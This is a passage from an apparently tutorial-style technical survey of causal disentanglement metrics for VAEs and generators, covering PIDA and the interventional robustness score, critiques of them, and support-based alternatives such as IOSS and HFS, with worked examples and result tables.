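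The inputs of such generators are usually statistically independent, so this notion is hard to apply to correlated properties, such as skin colour and hair colour. Besserve and colleagues therefore also look at variables inside the network, such as the channels of a layer. These can be correlated because they depend on the same inputs. A transformation is intrinsically disentangled if it amounts to changing only a particular subset of these internal variables.

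In practice, the method runs the generator twice to get two images. It then copies the values of some channels from the second run into the first and lets the rest of the network finish. If those channels form a module, the result is a hybrid with features of both images. Averaging the absolute change in each pixel over many pairs gives a map of what the module affects. The procedure requires no labels.

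A group of variables in a layer formally counts as a module if any values they can take are compatible with any values of the layer's other variables. An intervention that respects this condition always produces an image the original generator could have produced, which Besserve and colleagues call a faithful counterfactual. Suppose a generator has learned the two-printer workshop perfectly and never makes blue spheres. If it has separate channels for colour and shape, copying "blue" into a sphere takes it outside its usual range. The colour channels then do not count as a module, even though the result might be a good blue sphere. PIDA, by contrast, requires blue spheres for its test and does not penalise an encoder for their absence from the printers' output.

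| Definition | What the experimenter changes | What stays fixed | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIDA (Suter and colleagues) | The other factors, by intervention | The latent's own factor | The latent's average does not change |
| Wang and Jordan | The other latents, by intervention | Nothing else | The latent's distribution does not change |
| Encoder consistency (Shu and colleagues) | The other factors, by redrawing | The latent's own factor | The latent does not change |
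| Generator consistency (Shu and colleagues) | The other latents, by redrawing | The factor's own latent | The factor does not change in the generated image |
| Extrinsic (Besserve and colleagues) | One input of the generator | The other inputs | This reproduces the chosen transformation of the image |
| Intrinsic (Besserve and colleagues) | Some internal variables of the generator | The other internal variables | This reproduces the chosen transformation of the image |

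Suter and colleagues describe PIDA as a contribution to the idea of extrinsic disentanglement, but the two involve different interventions. PIDA measures how an encoder's latents respond to changes in the true factors, while extrinsic disentanglement concerns how generated images respond to changes in the generator's inputs.

### Factors that need several latents

Two latents can describe an angle by its sine and cosine. Each depends only on the angle, so each passes the PIDA test alone, but neither determines the angle by itself. For example, the cosine is the same at 60° and 300°.

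Other encoders pass only if the test treats several factors as a group. Marconato and colleagues mention an encoder that describes an object's position in polar coordinates. The latent for distance from the centre depends on both horizontal and vertical position, so it is entangled if these are separate factors. Colour and shape may still have no effect on it.

Suter and colleagues therefore define PIDA for groups: a set of latents, a set of factors they should represent, and a set of nuisance factors that should not affect them. For the grasping robot, the relevant factors might be shape and weight, and the nuisance factor might be colour. The remaining factors vary as usual, and the calculation averages over them. Making the nuisance set smaller turns a test of disentanglement into a narrower test of robustness to particular changes.

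Larger groups of relevant factors make the test easier to pass. If all the factors belong to one group, no factor is left outside it to change, so every encoder passes. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, putting nose shape and sky colour in the same group would allow a latent to mix them. They consider the choice of groups fundamentally psychological, because it depends on which mixtures a person can still understand.

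## How is the interventional robustness score computed, and what does it miss?

PIDA is the shift in a latent's average when someone sets the other factors as well as the latent's own factor. It gives a separate number for every combination of factor values. Suter and colleagues condense these numbers into the interventional robustness score (IRS), which is at most 1.

### Worst case, then average

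The calculation for one latent and its supposed factor has three steps:

- For each value of the factor, find the setting of the other factors that gives the largest PIDA.
- Average these maxima over the factor's values, counting each value as often as it occurs in the data.
- Divide the result by the largest distance between the latent's overall average and its average when someone sets every factor. Subtract the ratio from 1.

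As a formula, with G_−i standing for all factors except G_i,

The interventional robustness score (IRS) is 1 − A/B, where A is the maximum over g_−i of the post-interventional disagreement (PIDA), averaged over g_i, and B is the maximum over g of d(E[Z_j], E[Z_j | do(G = g)]).

A score of 1 means the other factors never move the latent while its own factor stays fixed. A score of 0 means they move it as far, on average, as all the factors together can move it from its overall average. Suter and colleagues compare the score to R² in regression, with worst-case deviations in place of variance.

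Training without labels does not specify which factor each latent represents, so Suter and colleagues compute a latent's score once for each factor, assuming each time that the latent represents that factor. They keep the highest score and take the latent to represent the factor that produced it.

Using the maximum makes the score sensitive to rare failures. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common combinations of factor values, and a latent copies a binary factor correctly in all but two of them, one for each value of the factor. The latent still carries 0.98 bits of information about the factor, out of a possible 1. But for each value of the factor, one setting of the other factors moves the latent 0.998 away from its average for that value, while the latent is never more than 0.5 from its overall average. The ratio is almost 2, so the score is about −1. The score for any other factor is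 about 0, so the matching step would pick the wrong factor. Someone building a safety-critical system might want a score this strict, but a low score is hard to interpret without looking at the latent.

Like PIDA, the score works for groups. If one factor records which camera took a photograph, an engineer can measure how much changing only the camera moves a set of latents. Suter and colleagues suggest choosing the latents that predict best among those that pass a robustness threshold.

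### Estimating the score from labelled images

Calculating IRS exactly would require interventions on the real objects. Suter and colleagues instead estimate it from an ordinary dataset. They use their result that, in a disentangled process, adjusting for the other factors removes the need for a record of the confounders. Every image needs a label for every factor, and the user must first divide continuous factors into bins.

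The program encodes all the images and counts how often each combination of factor values occurs. It groups the images by the value of the latent's own factor, then divides each group into subgroups by the values of the other factors. For each group, it compares the latent's average over the whole group with its average in each subgroup and keeps the largest difference. It then averages these differences, weighting each group by its size.

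A plain average over a group would include the effect of any correlation between the factors. The program therefore gives each image the weight

w = p(r) / (N × p(g)),

where N is the number of images, g is the image's full combination of factor values, and r is the part of that combination that the intervention leaves alone. Images with rare combinations get larger weights.

For example, take two binary factors and the latent Z = (G_1 + G_2)/2. The latent is 0 when both factors are 0, 1 when both are 1, and 0.5 otherwise, so it is thoroughly entangled. First suppose that all four combinations are equally common. With G_1 set to 0, the latent averages 0.25. Setting G_2 as well makes it 0 or 0.5, which are both 0.25 away from that average. The deviation is also 0.25 when G_1 is set to 1. The latent's overall average is 0.5 and its extremes are 0 and 1, so the largest deviation is 0.5. The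 score for G_1 is therefore 1 − 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, and by symmetry the score for G_2 is the same.

Now suppose that 45 of 100 images have both factors at 0, 45 have both at 1, and 5 have each mixed combination. Among the 50 images with G_1 = 0, the latent's plain average is 0.05. In this group, the latent for an image with G_2 = 1 differs from that average by 0.45, so plain conditioning would give an estimate of 1 − 0.45/0.5 = 0.1.

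The weights correct this. Each of the 45 images with both factors at 0 has weight 0.5/45 = 1/90, and each of the five with G_1 = 0 and G_2 = 1 has weight 0.5/5 = 1/10. A rare image therefore counts nine times as much as a common one. The weighted average is again 0.25 and the score 0.5, as they were without the correlation.

| How often the factors agree | Weighted estimate | Plain conditioning |
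|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Suter and colleagues proved that the estimator's running time grows linearly with the number of images, since hash tables let the program sort the images in a fixed number of passes. The number of images it needs is a harder constraint, because the number of combinations of factor values grows exponentially with the number of factors. Five factors with ten values each have 100,000 combinations. Suter and colleagues say that the estimates usually work well when each group of factors being compared contains one to three factors. Coarser bins reduce the number of images required but make the score less sensitive.

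### When a combination never occurs

The last row of the table shows that the score fails when the factors always agree. The dataset then contains only images with both factors at 0 or both at 1. The group with G_1 = 0 has only one subgroup, G_2 = 0, and the latent is 0 in both. The latent also doesn't differ between the group with G_1 = 1 and its only subgroup, so the score is 1.0, even though the latent depends equally on both factors.

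The definition of IRS requires the latent's average under do(G_1 = 0, G_2 = 1). No image has that combination, so positivity fails. The estimator takes its maximum only over the subgroups that appear in the dataset. G_1, G_2 and their average are equal in every image, so no calculation on this dataset could distinguish them.

The figure of 1.0 holds only if the program rescales the weights in each group to sum to 1. The published formula omits this step. The omission makes no difference when every combination of factor values occurs, but when the factors always agree, the weights in each group sum to only 0.5. This has the same effect as giving the missing images a latent value of 0. The score is then 0.5, which is right only by accident. Adding 10 to every latent value should leave the score unchanged, but it would make it −9.5.

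Even when a combination can occur, a dataset may not contain it. If the factors agree 99.9% of the time, about 37% of datasets with 1,000 images would contain no image in which they disagree, and the entangled latent would score 1.0 on those datasets.

Missing combinations can also lower the score. In the two-printer workshop, the latent that equals 1 for spheres and 0 for cubes, plus 0.4 for anything blue, would score 0.71 with images of all four kinds of object. The workshop's own images include no blue spheres, and the estimate from them is 0.65. Blue spheres would add some disagreement to the numerator, but they would also have the latent's most extreme value, so leaving them out shrinks the denominator proportionally more than the numerator.

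### Five models on dSprites

Suter and colleagues tested IRS on five kinds of VAE, each with ten latents, using dSprites, a dataset of images of a flat figure that varies in shape, scale, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position. They compared IRS with two older scores. The feature-importance score, also called DCI disentanglement, uses a model trained to predict each factor from the latents, and measures whether each latent is useful for predicting only one factor. The mutual-information score measures whether each latent shares information with only one factor. A separate measure, informativeness, is how accurately all the latents together predict the factors.

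| Model | IRS | Feature importance | Mutual information | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-TCVAE | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Annealed β-VAE | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| FactorVAE | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| DIP-VAE | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| VAE | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

β-TCVAE came first on IRS and last on both feature importance and informativeness. Suter and colleagues note that its designers had not treated shape as a factor when they tuned it, and that the trained model used only a few of its ten latents.

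Unused latents complicate any such score. The earlier latent that always equals 7 never deviates from its average, so its IRS is undefined (0/0). To combine the ten scores into one, Suter and colleagues weight each latent by its largest deviation, which gives a constant latent zero weight. They say that the feature-importance score used a simple average, in which unused latents count fully, although their appendix describes a weighted average. Part of the disagreement over β-TCVAE may therefore come from how the scores were averaged.

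The table is weak evidence about which method is best. It covers one trained model per method, with settings copied from the original publications, and Locatello and colleagues found that random seeds and settings affect such scores more than the choice of method does. The experiment also didn't test the correction for confounding, because dSprites contains every combination of factors exactly once and so has no confounding for the weights to correct.

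The results for individual latents are more informative. Across all 50, IRS and the mutual-information score were clearly correlated, but some latents scored high on mutual information and low on IRS. One of DIP-VAE's latents was in the top 18% on feature importance and the top third on mutual information, but in the bottom 4% on IRS. Its average value was almost a linear function of the figure's scale. But when Suter and colleagues held the scale fixed and changed either position coordinate or the orientation, the latent's value shifted considerably.

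The older scores did not detect this because they measure one factor at a time. The effects of position and orientation were noisy when taken separately and partly visible only in combination. To show these effects, Suter and colleagues plot a latent against each of the other factors, with one line for each value of its own factor. The lines are flat for a robust latent, but they were not flat for this one. The plots give an engineer more information than the score alone.

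### Can correlated factors share a latent?

In *On Causally Disentangled Representations*, Reddy, Godfrey L and Balasubramanian (2021) kept Suter and colleagues' model of the data but criticised their score, IRS. They argued that a single latent could encode two highly correlated factors without being penalised, and that a model could score well after very little training.

To demonstrate both, they made 432 images in which every cylinder was red, every cone green and every cube blue. They trained a β-VAE, a β-TCVAE, a DIP-VAE and a FactorVAE on these images, with shape and colour as the factors. All four scored 0.99 on IRS but only 0.10 to 0.13 on DCI disentanglement. In images generated by the β-VAE, colour changed whenever shape did. The β-VAE also scored 0.99 after only ten passes through the data, when its reconstructions were still poor.

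The objection about correlated factors is too broad. In the worked example, a latent shared equally by two factors scored 0.5 whether the factors agreed 50% or 90% of the time. The score rose to 1.0 only when one factor completely determined the other, as happens with shape and colour in the 432 images. That violates positivity, which high correlation alone would not do.

These images also cannot support the objection about training. Every group of cubes is also a group of blue objects, so setting the colour after setting the shape selects the same images. The disagreement is therefore zero for any encoder, trained or not, and IRS should be close to 1. To show that IRS gives untrained models high scores more generally, Reddy and colleagues would have needed to repeat the test on data with all the combinations.

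A narrower form of the objection is correct, because IRS depends only on the encoder and so doesn't measure whether the decoder produces good images. It also averages over latents whether or not every factor has one. On dSprites, a model that encoded vertical position perfectly and discarded the other four factors would score 1. β-TCVAE had the highest IRS and the lowest informativeness, which fits this pattern and is a reason to report the two scores together, as Suter and colleagues did.

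### Unconfoundedness and counterfactual generativeness

Reddy and colleagues proposed two additional scores. Both begin by using IRS to match each factor with a fixed number of latents. Unconfoundedness, or UC, then measures how much the matched sets overlap:

UC = 1 − average over pairs of factors of (latents in both sets) / (latents in either set).

UC is 1 if no two factors share a latent and 0 if all the factors have the same set of latents. If one factor's set is latents 1, 2 and 3 and another's is latents 2, 3 and 6, they share two of the four latents, so UC is 0.5. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that this score is generous for so large an overlap, and recommend using UC to compare models rather than as an absolute measure.

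On the 432 images, all four models had a UC of 0. Reddy and colleagues present this as an improvement on IRS, but the result is just as predetermined. When the data cannot distinguish two factors, IRS gives the best possible score and UC gives the worst. Here, holding the shape fixed selects the same images as holding the colour fixed, so every latent has the same IRS for both factors. The matching step therefore gives both factors the same latents, even if the encoder has one latent for shape and another for colour.

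Counterfactual generativeness, or CG, tests the decoder. For each image and factor, the procedure is:

1. Replace the latents matched to the factor with values far from their current ones, and decode the result.
2. Use a separately trained classifier to measure how much the probability of the factor's original value has changed.
3. Go back to the original latents, replace all the others instead, and measure the change again.
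4. Take the absolute difference between the two changes.

CG is the average of these differences. For a picture of a ball, replacing the background latents should change the background completely, and replacing all the other latents should not change it at all. The changes are then 1 and 0, so the score is 1. Because the formula uses an absolute difference, it would also give 1 if the matched latents had no effect and the others controlled the background entirely. A high CG therefore indicates disentanglement only if the matching is right. The models trained on the 432 images scored between 0.01 and 0.04.

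Reddy and colleagues also trained models on all of dSprites and on a restricted version in which squares were always small and in the top left, ellipses medium-sized and in the middle, and hearts large and in the bottom right. Shape and size therefore determined each other. For the UC figures below, one latent is matched to each factor.

| Model | IRS, all of dSprites | IRS, restricted | UC, all of dSprites | UC, restricted |
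|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| DIP-VAE | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| FactorVAE | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Removing combinations should make disentanglement harder, and UC fell for all four models. IRS rose for three of them, which is expected if the missing combinations hid some of the entanglement. But on a restricted version of MPI3D, a dataset of robot arm images, IRS fell for all four models, including a drop from 0.57 to 0.18 for the β-VAE. Missing combinations can raise or lower the estimate, and the models also differed because each version of the data required new training.

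On the full dSprites dataset, β-TCVAE had the highest IRS of the four models, as in 2019. It also had the highest DCI disentanglement, at 0.43, so its last place on feature importance in 2019 did not recur. DIP-VAE's IRS was 0.43 in 2019 and 0.12 here, where it had the same penalty weights but more latents, so figures from different studies are hard to compare.

### CANDLE

Most datasets for testing disentanglement have independent factors and plain backgrounds, so Reddy and colleagues created CANDLE, which has dependent factors and realistic backgrounds. It contains 12,546 computer-generated images of simple objects in scenes such as a beach or a garage. Its six factors are the scene, the object's shape, size, colour and angle, and the position of an artificial light.

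Some of the confounding comes from rules about which objects can appear in which scenes. For instance, there are no large objects in the hall, no yellow objects on the bridge, and no cones in the tunnel. Reddy and colleagues introduced these rules to keep the images realistic and the objects visible. Another source is each scene's natural light, which is unlabeled and interacts with the artificial light. An object's apparent size also depends on its distance from the camera.

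CANDLE's factors have 21,600 possible combinations, so at least 42% of them are missing. Its visible confounding consists largely of forbidden combinations, which violate positivity. These violations make CANDLE a hard test for models but also a poor dataset for estimating IRS. UC and CG have the same problem because they use IRS for matching.

The table shows results with five latents matched to each factor. The last two models are semi-supervised, with labels for 10% of the images. The last one also uses a box around each object, and its training gives extra weight to reconstructing the box's contents.

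| Model | IRS | DCI disentanglement | UC | CG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| DIP-VAE | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| FactorVAE | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| FactorVAE with labels | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| FactorVAE with labels and boxes | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

These figures support the objection about poor models much better than the 432 images do. The models reconstructed the scenes well but often left out the objects, which occupy only a small part of each picture. Reddy and colleagues attribute much of the CG score to the scene alone. Three of the four unsupervised models still have an IRS above 0.8. A model whose latents describe little except the scene can score this high, because changing an object it leaves out does not change its latents. The missing combinations may also have raised the scores,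 and the published results do not separate the two effects.

The boxes helped the model keep objects in its reconstructions, though some generated images then contained more than one object. The boxes raised UC by only 0.03, and Reddy and colleagues do not report how much the scores vary between training runs. UC also depends on the number of latents matched to each factor. The model with boxes scored 0.18 when that number was seven instead of five.

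### How IRS compares with other metrics

Other metrics that hold factors fixed have a weakness that IRS mostly avoids. The FactorVAE score, for example, holds one factor fixed in a batch of images, notes which latent varies least, and measures how accurately a classifier can tell from this which factor was fixed. Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019), in *Evaluating Disentangled Representations*, showed that it can give a perfect score to entangled latents. Their example has three independent factors and three latents:

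- Z_1 = 0.5 G_1 + 0.4 G_2 + 0.5 G_3
- Z_2 = 0.4 G_1 + 0.5 G_2 + 0.5 G_3
- Z_3 = 0.4 G_1 + 0.4 G_2 + 0.6 G_3

Fixing G_1 reduces the variation of Z_1 slightly more than that of Z_2 or Z_3, and the same holds for G_2 with Z_2 and G_3 with Z_3. With a large enough batch, the classifier can therefore always identify the fixed factor, and the FactorVAE score would be perfect. Sepliarskaia and colleagues did not test IRS, but it is easy to calculate if each factor is equally likely to be −1 or 1. With G_1 fixed, the other factors can still move Z_1 by 0.9, and all three together can move it by 1.4, so its IRS is 1 − 0.9/1.4, or 0.36. Z_2 also scores 0.36, and Z_3 scores 0.43.

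Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022) reviewed IRS alongside other disentanglement metrics in *Measuring Disentanglement*. They trained β-VAEs with 36 combinations of settings on two datasets and ranked the resulting models with each metric. The rankings often agreed only weakly, and some pairs of metrics were negatively correlated, so the choice of metric can determine which model a researcher selects.

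For their remaining tests, Carbonneau and colleagues replaced trained encoders with formulas, so they knew how each latent depended on the factors. Most of the metrics gave a perfect score to latents that copied their factors, but IRS did not. They attribute this to binning. If a factor ranges from 0 to 1 and each bin has a width of 0.1, a perfect latent can still differ by about 0.05 from its average within a bin. Its largest deviation from its overall average is 0.5, so the score is about 0.9. IRS was 0.9 when the formulas copied each factor into two latents, and 0.8 when they encoded angles by sine and cosine. Narrower bins would help but require more data.

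When Carbonneau and colleagues gradually replaced the latents with random noise, IRS fell linearly. They consider this ideal for a measure of how much the latents reveal about the factors. It is less desirable for a measure of disentanglement, because a noisy latent may still depend on only one factor. In theory, the noise should cancel out because PIDA compares averages. But when 20,000 samples are spread over eight factors with ten bins each, almost every subgroup contains only one sample, so averaging can't remove the noise.

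They also mixed neighbouring factors in increasing proportions. IRS and the other metrics that hold factors fixed gave these mixtures high scores. The worked example shows why IRS does this. An equal mixture of two binary factors scores 0.5, and an equal mixture of five scores 0.2. A score of 0 requires a latent like the earlier one that equals 1 for white cubes and black spheres, where knowing one factor doesn't help predict the latent's value. A latent can therefore score 0.5 even when it is as entangled as a sum of two factors can be.

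In another test, Carbonneau and colleagues kept a perfect set of latents but computed the metrics with labels for only some of the eight factors. Most scores stayed the same, but IRS fell. IRS is computed as if fixing all the labelled factors fixes the latents, which is false for a latent that encodes an unlabelled factor. This test may matter more in practice because real datasets rarely have labels for everything that affects an image, so a low IRS may reflect missing labels instead of a bad encoder.

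Carbonneau and colleagues conclude that researchers should use metrics like IRS with great caution, and recommend DCI with a random forest as the best all-round choice. However, their controlled tests used only independent factors, so they did not examine the correlated case, where IRS has its main theoretical advantage. DCI relies on prediction, so Almudévar and Ortega's objection about yellow bananas applies to it. IRS can correct for the correlation if the labels are complete and every relevant combination of factor values appears in the data.

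## Can causal disentanglement be detected without interventions?

IRS needs a label for every factor, and most datasets have none. Wang and Jordan therefore looked for evidence of causal disentanglement in the latents alone. Their definition allows latents to share a confounder but not to affect one another, so a correlation between latents doesn't show whether they are disentangled. They proposed ignoring how often each combination of latent values occurs and checking only which combinations occur.

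### Why a confounder leaves the support alone

The support of a variable is the set of values it can take. Latents have independent support if the values one can take do not depend on the values of the others. On a scatter plot, two such latents with bounded ranges fill a rectangle, even if most points lie near a diagonal.

Wang and Jordan proved that disentangled latents have independent support if the confounder satisfies positivity. Here positivity means that every value a latent can take stays possible whatever the value of the confounder. The proof compares setting Z_2 with observing it. Writing c for a value of the confounder,

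p(z_1 | do(z_2)) = Σ p(z_1 | z_2, c) p(c)

p(z_1 | z_2) = Σ p(z_1 | z_2, c) p(c | z_2).

The two sums differ only in their weights, which are p(c) for setting Z_2 and p(c | z_2) for observing it. By Bayes' rule, p(c | z_2) = p(c) p(z_2 | c) / p(z_2), and positivity keeps p(z_2 | c) above zero. Observing z_2 therefore makes some values of the confounder less likely but rules none of them out, so both sums give non-zero probability to the same values of Z_1. When the latents are disentangled, setting Z_2 has no effect on Z_1, so the sum for setting Z_2 equals p(z_1). Z_1 can then take all its usual values whatever the observed value of Z_2.

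The two-printer workshop violates positivity. If printer A used blue once in a thousand prints, one object in 4,000 would be a blue sphere. Colour and shape would then have independent support, even though positivity would still fail because printer B makes no spheres. Positivity is therefore stronger than necessary for independent support.

The theorem implies that latents without independent support affect each other or violate positivity. But independent support does not rule out effects between latents, because one latent can make some values of another more likely without changing the support.

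### From a rectangle to a score

Wang and Jordan illustrate the idea with a latent Z_1 that ranges from 1 to 2 and a latent Z_2 that ranges from 0 to 2, which together fill a rectangle. Their sum ranges from 1 to 4, and their difference, Z_1 − Z_2, ranges from −1 to 2. If the sum is 4, both latents must equal 2, so the difference is 0. If the sum is 1, the difference must be 1, but if the sum is 2.5, the difference can be anything from −0.5 to 1.5. A representation that replaces the latents with their sum and difference therefore fills only four ninths of the square that its two ranges span, however strongly Z_1 and Z_2 are correlated.

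This works because the ranges are bounded. In the earlier example of foot length and height, both factors were Gaussian, so they could take any pair of values, and so could their sum and difference. Support therefore can't distinguish the entangled latents from the disentangled ones.

The independence-of-support score, or IOSS, measures how far a set of latents is from filling its box. Each latent is first rescaled to run from 0 to 1. IOSS is then the largest distance from any point in the box to the nearest combination of values the latents can take. It is 0 for independent support, and lower is better. For the sum and difference above it is 0.47, the distance from an empty corner to the edge of the filled region. For two identical latents it is 0.71.

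With a finite dataset, one scatters K random points U_k through the box and measures how far each is from the closest of the n encoded images:

sample IOSS = max over k of ( min over i of ‖U_k − Z_i‖² ).

Even perfect latents leave gaps between images, so scores are comparable only when the numbers of images, latents and random points are the same. Wang and Jordan suggest replacing the maximum and minimum with quantiles to make the score less sensitive to outliers. Their illustration used 10^d random points per image, where d is the number of latents. With three latents, that was 1,000 points per image, and ten latents would require ten billion.

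### When does independent support single out the factors?

To use the score in training, one also needs to know that entangled latents cannot fill a box. Wang and Jordan give conditions under which any two sets of latents with independent support must be the same up to order and an invertible function of each latent:

- Each set of latents fills a box whose sides are closed intervals.
- A differentiable, invertible map h turns one set into the other. If an output of h depends on a particular latent anywhere, it does so everywhere.
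- Each output of h is invertible in each latent separately. The theorem's wording asks this of every latent, which would exclude even a simple reordering, so it presumably means the latents on which the output depends.
- A technical condition ensures that every edge of the box constrains the map.

Five other researchers found a counterexample to an earlier version of the theorem, which had weaker conditions. Independent support alone is not enough. For example, if two latents fill a square, we can rotate the points near its centre by an angle that shrinks smoothly to zero before the edges. The points still fill the square, but near its centre each new latent depends on both old ones. The second condition rules this out because the latents are mixed in some places and not in others.

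The theorem also requires continuous latents. The earlier binary latent, which equals 1 for white cubes and black spheres and 0 for the rest, is entangled. Yet together with a perfect shape latent it takes all four combinations of values, so the pair has independent support.

IOSS checks only the first condition. Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) object in *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* that the proof relies on a very strong assumption about the map, which the training method does nothing to enforce.

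### Telling true factors from scrambled ones

Wang and Jordan tested the score on images selected from four datasets so that the factors had correlations above 0.8. They used the true factors as the disentangled latents and created the entangled version by adding a random cubic polynomial of all the factors to each one. A score passed if it indicated less entanglement for the true factors than for the entangled version. The table shows how often each score passed.

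| Score | MPI3D | SmallNORB | dSprites | Cars3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOSS | 99.8% | 96.8% | 98.0% | 89.2% |
| Total correlation | 85.8% | 7.0% | 16.2% | 9.0% |
| Wasserstein dependency | 95.6% | 47.8% | 31.0% | 96.4% |
| IRS (uses the true factors) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Total correlation and Wasserstein dependency both measure statistical dependence between latents. On three datasets, total correlation did much worse than guessing, which would be right half of the time. It usually gave the scrambled latents the better score, as expected when the true factors are strongly correlated. IOSS did not have this problem, although Wasserstein dependency did better than IOSS on Cars3D.

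The test used no images or trained encoder. Random polynomials also tend to bend a box into another shape, and a scrambling that preserved the box, like the twist, would have been much harder to detect.

In a second experiment, Wang and Jordan added IOSS as a penalty when training VAEs on the same four datasets, with factor correlations of about 0.8. The resulting latents had a higher IRS than those of a plain VAE, a β-VAE, a β-TCVAE or a FactorVAE. IRS rose as the penalty grew, while the models' fit to the data stayed about the same. The stable fit matters because IRS can be high for latents that encode very little.

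### Checking two latents at a time

Roth and colleagues independently reached the same principle, which they call factorised support, by looking for a weaker requirement than statistical independence. They doubted that every combination of many factors is possible, and pointed out that no realistic dataset could contain them all. Their method, Hausdorff Factorized Support (HFS), therefore checks the latents in pairs.

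For each pair of latents, the program forms every combination of the values found in a batch of images, then finds the combination farthest from the nearest pair of values from a real image. Training reduces the sum of these distances over all pairs of latents. Mapping every image to the same point would reduce the sum to zero, so the training objective also includes the usual reconstruction term.

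The pairwise version takes less computation but is also weaker. Suppose there are three binary latents, and the third equals 1 exactly when the first two differ. Every pair of latents then takes all four combinations of values, but only four of the eight possible triples occur.

Roth and colleagues trained models on images with correlated factors and scored them on images with uncorrelated factors. The table gives median DCI disentanglement scores on a scale of 0 to 100. In the rows marked "shared", one factor was correlated with all the others during training.

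| Images | Correlation in training | β-VAE | HFS alone | β-VAE with HFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | None | 70.7 | 78.3 | 91.2 |
| Shapes3D | Three pairs | 37.1 | 47.5 | 47.9 |
| Shapes3D | Shared | 38.0 | 46.2 | 63.5 |
| dSprites | None | 32.2 | 34.9 | 49.9 |
| dSprites | Shared | 11.4 | 15.1 | 15.8 |
| MPI3D | None | 25.6 | 32.8 | 32.8 |
| MPI3D | Shared | 11.8 | 16.1 | 16.1 |

The last two columns match on MPI3D because tuning set the β-VAE's own penalty to zero. HFS helped in every row, but on Shapes3D it added 20.5 points without correlation and 25.5 with a shared confounder, so much of the benefit has little to do with correlated factors. Correlation still lowered scores a great deal, and the scores for dSprites and MPI3D with a shared confounder remained very low.

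One reason may be that the factors had factorised support only in theory. The formula that produced the correlations gives every combination a non-zero probability, but with three correlated pairs, a combination at opposite extremes was about 10⁻²² times as likely as a matching one. No dataset would contain such a combination, and HFS is computed only from the samples in a batch.

### Conditioning on the factors

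Funke and colleagues' alternative keeps statistical independence but applies it only once a factor is known. Funke and colleagues train an encoder with labels to predict each factor from its own latent, and also minimise the conditional mutual information between the latents. For two factors, the aim is

I(Z_1; Z_2 | G_1) = 0 and I(Z_1; Z_2 | G_2) = 0.

In a linear example, an encoder trained only to predict the factors estimated each one as 0.81 times its own noisy measurement plus 0.14 times the other factor's measurement. With the conditional penalty, each latent used only its own factor's measurement. If the factors are foot length and height, then once foot length is known, the foot latent varies only with measurement noise, which carries no information about the height latent. A foot latent that also used the height measurement would still vary with height at a fixed foot length, which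 would violate the condition.

For neural networks, Funke and colleagues shuffle one latent among images with the same label and train an adversary, a second network, to tell the shuffled pairs of latents from real ones. The encoder learns to produce pairs that the adversary can't distinguish from shuffled ones.

This approach does not need bounded factors, so it can handle the Gaussian case, where IOSS fails, but it does need labels for the factors. Hu and Chen (2026) found in *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* that these labels can be too coarse. Suppose the labels record a person's identity and whether they are walking or running. The "walking" label covers both strolling and brisk walking, and one person hardly ever walks briskly. Pace is then correlated with identity among the recordings labelled "walking". Forcing the activity latent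 to be independent of the identity latent can erase the difference between a stroll and a brisk walk, which the model needs to tell brisk walking from running.

Hu and Chen therefore group the recordings within each label into clusters, condition on the clusters, and refine both the clusters and the latents during training. The method still needs the original labels, and it replaces interventions with the assumption that the clusters match the real sub-types.

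They compared it with other methods on seven datasets. One task was to classify a coloured digit as even or odd after the correlations with colour had reversed. Their method was right 85.2% of the time, compared with 79.2% for ordinary supervised training, 66.5% for HFS and 58.5% for Funke and colleagues' method. HFS did worse than ordinary training on six of the seven datasets, and Funke and colleagues' method did worse on four. These figures measure prediction, not disentanglement, and the three image datasets had hidden correlations by design, but the results do show that both remedies can reduce accuracy when their assumptions fail.

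### Recombination, orthogonality and cliffs

Other recent methods need neither labels nor interventions. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* assumes factorised support and tests it by making new images. It encodes two images, swaps a random selection of latents between them and decodes the result. Training gives one reward for realism, measured by a diffusion model already trained on the same dataset, and another when encoding the new image returns the swapped latents. On Shapes3D, DCI disentanglement was 0.18 without these two rewards and 0.89 with both.

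The user must also choose the swapping rule. A face has one nose, so a nose latent may replace only another nose latent. In a scene with several objects, any object may replace any other. Applying the object rule to Shapes3D's attributes reduced the score to 0.13. The rule therefore adds knowledge about the factors that the images alone don't provide.

Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, combine factorised support with a condition on the mixing function. A small change in one factor must alter the pixels in a direction perpendicular to the change from any other factor:

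Σ over pixels of (∂x/∂g_i)(∂x/∂g_j) = 0 for i ≠ j.

Two lamps that light separate parts of a picture satisfy this condition, but a lamp's brightness and an object's paleness may not, because both can lighten the same pixels. The theorem also requires a very smooth mixing function, and any interaction between factors must be visible when the factors vary one at a time. Under these conditions, the data determine the factors up to order and an invertible function of each, even if the factors are correlated.

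Orthogonality alone would not be enough. One can describe a ball's position on a rectangular field by its two coordinates or by its distance and direction from the centre, and both descriptions satisfy the equation. But only the coordinates have factorised support, because at the distance of the corner flags only four directions are possible. What counts as a factor depends on the shape of the field. On a fan-shaped field, such as a baseball outfield, the same reasoning would favour distance and direction from the point of the fan.

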